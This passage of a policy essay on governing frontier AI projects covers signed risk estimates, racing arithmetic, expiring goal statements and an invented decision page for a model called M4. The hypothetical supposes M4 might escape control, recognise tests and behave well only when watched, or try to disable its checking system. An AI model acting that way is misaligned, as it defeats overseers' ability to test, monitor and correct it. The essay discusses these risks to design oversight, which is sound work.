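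Signed statements work well for company accounts because auditors inspect the accounts every year and a false figure often comes to light within a few years. But a leader who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent may never be proved wrong. Signing that estimate commits the leader to very little unless the statement also includes predictions that someone can check sooner.

### Boilerplate, lawsuits and rivals

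A rule can make stock phrases harder to use by requiring facts specific to each project, such as risk estimates from two separate teams, the test results behind them and the reasons for any change since the last statement. Lawyers could still turn some of this into routine, and leaders might settle on a number that sounds responsible, though that would be harder if the number came from a team they didn't control.

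Legal exposure is a more serious problem. If a company's leaders put a 5 per cent risk in writing and an accident follows, the victims' lawyers will quote the document to show that the leaders knew of the danger. Careful lawyers will therefore advise leaders to write as little as possible. Congress could bar the use of honest acknowledgements as evidence of fault, while keeping heavy penalties for concealing an estimate. American law already stops people from using the official conclusions of air accident investigations in lawsuits for damages, partly so that investigators can be frank. But protecting acknowledgements could make it harder for victims to win compensation from leaders who saw the danger and did nothing. A reasonable compromise would protect the estimate but not a decision to proceed when the risk exceeds the stated limit.

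The leaders of a national project would have less to fear from courts, which rarely hold the US government liable for policy choices, and would worry more about other countries. Barnett and Scher point out that one advantage of leaving AI to private companies is that it would alarm China less than a full military project. If the head of a national project announced that its next model might escape control, foreign governments would learn that the project was close to building something very powerful. They might then speed up their own work or try to sabotage the project.

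The leaders could reduce this danger by giving the full acknowledgement to the board and Congress and publishing only a summary, but then outsiders couldn't check the full statement. The argument for secrecy is weaker once a project has decided to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse advises a US project that pauses because of an imminent danger to tell China, and ideally to provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability. Without such evidence, a rival might suspect a trick to make it slow down too.

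Leaders might also acknowledge the danger and use it as a reason to go faster. They could sincerely write that AI might kill everyone and that their country must therefore build it before a careless rival does. If they acknowledged only the danger, the statement would help them raise money and dismiss critics. They should also state what they expect to gain by racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises the chance of a catastrophic accident from 2 to 5 per cent and lowers the chance that a rival gets there first from 40 to 30 per cent. Because racing adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and removes 10 from the risk of a rival's victory, it makes sense only if that victory would be at least 30 per cent as bad as the catastrophe.

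A leader who had to write that down would at least reveal which figure the decision depended on. If it depended on the rival's progress, the estimate of that progress should come from the separate office that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. These measures would not stop a leader who thought defeat was as bad as extinction, but they would let the project's funders learn that their leader held this view.

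### Stating a goal

If a project's goal is written down, people can compare it with what the project does. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had written that they were building a bomb to deter a German one, Joseph Rotblat's colleagues could have asked at the end of 1944 whether the project still had a purpose. They might well have answered that it did, but they would have had to give a new reason, the war with Japan.

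Barnett and Scher also think benign goals could make a project less threatening to other countries. The project might promise to share the benefits of AI, or train its models not to take part in aggression. Barnett and Scher doubt that a project could make a promise to share benefits irreversible, so rivals would have to rely on softer promises. They also note that countries racing to build superintelligence probably want enough of a military advantage to take control of the world. If that is a project's real aim, a friendly statement will convince few rivals and may make them trust the project less.

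Most goal statements are too vague to restrict anyone. A useful test is whether a reader can name something the leaders might want to do that the statement forbids. "Benefit all of humanity" fails this test because almost any project's leaders believe they are doing that. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival passed at least partly, which may be why the promise was not kept in place.

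A precise goal could also reduce the danger directly. Barnett and Scher suggest that a project might be safer if it aimed for one particular strategic capability instead of building superintelligence and then deciding what to do with it. Such a project might need less capable AI, which would be easier to control. For example, the leaders of a project to defend power grids and hospitals from cyberattacks would have no obvious reason to train a model that excels at persuading people. However, rivals learn more from a precise goal, and they will probably notice its military uses.

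Goals sometimes have to change, so a good statement also needs rules for changing it. Karnofsky mentions the idea of a constitution that expires every few years unless a large majority votes to keep it. Similarly, a project could lose its authority to train new models unless its board renewed the project's purpose by a fixed date. With a deadline, nobody would need the courage to ask whether the original reason still holds. An expiry date would have made it harder for OpenAI to publish new principles that omitted, without explanation, its promise to help a careful rival. However, a board under pressure can renew a goal without much thought.

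The hardest problem is finding someone who can enforce the goal. State attorneys general have some power over companies with charitable parents, such as OpenAI, and shareholders can sue on other grounds. In a classified national project, few people would know whether the leaders had abandoned their goal, and a court might refuse to hear the case. Enforcement would then fall to Congress, which could withhold money, and to the project's board. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a special inspector general with the technical knowledge to audit the project and the power to demand documents.

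Employees may be the most effective enforcers, because a project can't replace its best researchers quickly. To play this role, they need to know the goal and be free to object without losing their careers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for a risk this uncertain. She favours a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. But employees may care more about their leader or their shares than about the stated mission, and they may agree with the leader about the risk because people who disagreed never joined.

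Both proposals therefore work only if someone outside management can read the document and a decision changes when its conditions are not met.

### A one-page acknowledgement

Suppose a government project has trained a model called M4, and its leaders want to use it to do AI research. The project's monitoring team, which only estimates risk, puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5 per cent, while the development team, which built the model, puts it at 0.1 per cent. Everything on the following page is invented, including the names.

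| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let M4 carry out research inside the project from 1 March |
| Event | Within 12 months, M4 escapes the project's control and causes at least 1,000 deaths or irreversible harm |
| Monitoring team | 5 per cent. M4 often recognises tests, so its good behaviour in them proves little |
| Development team | 0.1 per cent. M4 has no outside connection, and a second system checks everything it does |
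| Evidence that would change the estimates | A two-week trial that gives M4 realistic chances to disable the checking system. The monitoring team puts the chance of at least one attempt at 60 per cent, the development team at 5 per cent |
| Stopping point | The project will not use M4 while the average of the two estimates, weighted by the evidence, is above 1 per cent. The board set this limit before either team reported |
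| Purpose | To develop defences against cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids. This purpose lapses on 31 December unless four of the five board members renew it |
| Decision today | M4 stays switched off until the trials are complete |
| Names | Director: Helen Marsh. Monitoring: David Osei. Development: Anna Lindqvist. The board voted 4 to 1; Peter Raman's dissent is attached |

The page defines the event and the period so that both teams estimate the same thing. Otherwise the development team might estimate the risk over the next week while the monitoring team estimates it over the model's whole life, and their figures would differ even if they agreed about the danger.

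It also gives both numbers, because a single average would hide the disagreement. If Marsh considers the teams equally likely to be right, the risk is 2.55 per cent, halfway between their estimates. The geometric mean, another common way to combine estimates, is about 0.7 per cent. A director who wanted to proceed could get below the 1 per cent limit just by choosing the geometric mean, so the board has to choose the method beforehand.

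A reader can also use the two figures to work out how much confidence a decision implies. If Marsh acted as if the risk were 0.2 per cent, she would have to be 98 per cent sure that the monitoring team was wrong. She may have good reasons for being that sure, but she should have to give them.

The trial is useful because the teams expect different results. An attempt by M4 to disable the checking system is 12 times more likely if the monitoring team is right, so seeing one would raise the weighted risk from 2.55 to about 4.6 per cent. If M4 makes no attempt, the risk would fall to about 1.6 per cent, which is still above the limit. A second clean trial would lower it to about 0.8 per cent if the trials were independent, and the project could then use the model.

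M4's ability to recognise tests could undermine this reasoning. If the monitoring team thought M4 would usually notice the trial and behave well, it might put the chance of an attempt at 20 per cent. A clean result would then lower the risk only to about 2.3 per cent. The teams therefore have to record their predictions before the trial starts. Otherwise the development team could call a clean result proof of safety, and the monitoring team could say it had expected one.

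The 1 per cent limit keeps the arithmetic simple, but a real board should probably set a far lower one. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the NRC's requirement that designers show that a large meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. By that standard, even the development team's estimate of 1 in 1,000 would be ten times too high, and the board would have to refuse permission whichever team was right.

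Each person named on the page can be asked about a particular entry. Osei and Lindqvist sign only for their own estimates, so neither has to pretend to agree, and Marsh signs for the decision. Raman's dissent goes to a panel that must answer it in writing. If Osei and Lindqvist had both signed the whole page, each could have assumed that the other had checked it, as happened with the Nimrod.

The next page matters as much as this one. Suppose a month later a rival announces a better model, and the monitoring team's estimate drops from 5 to 0.5 per cent although there has been no trial. The new average would be 0.3 per cent, well below the limit. Anyone comparing the two pages would see that the estimate had fallen without any of the evidence that was supposed to change it, and would know to ask Osei who had spoken to him between the two.
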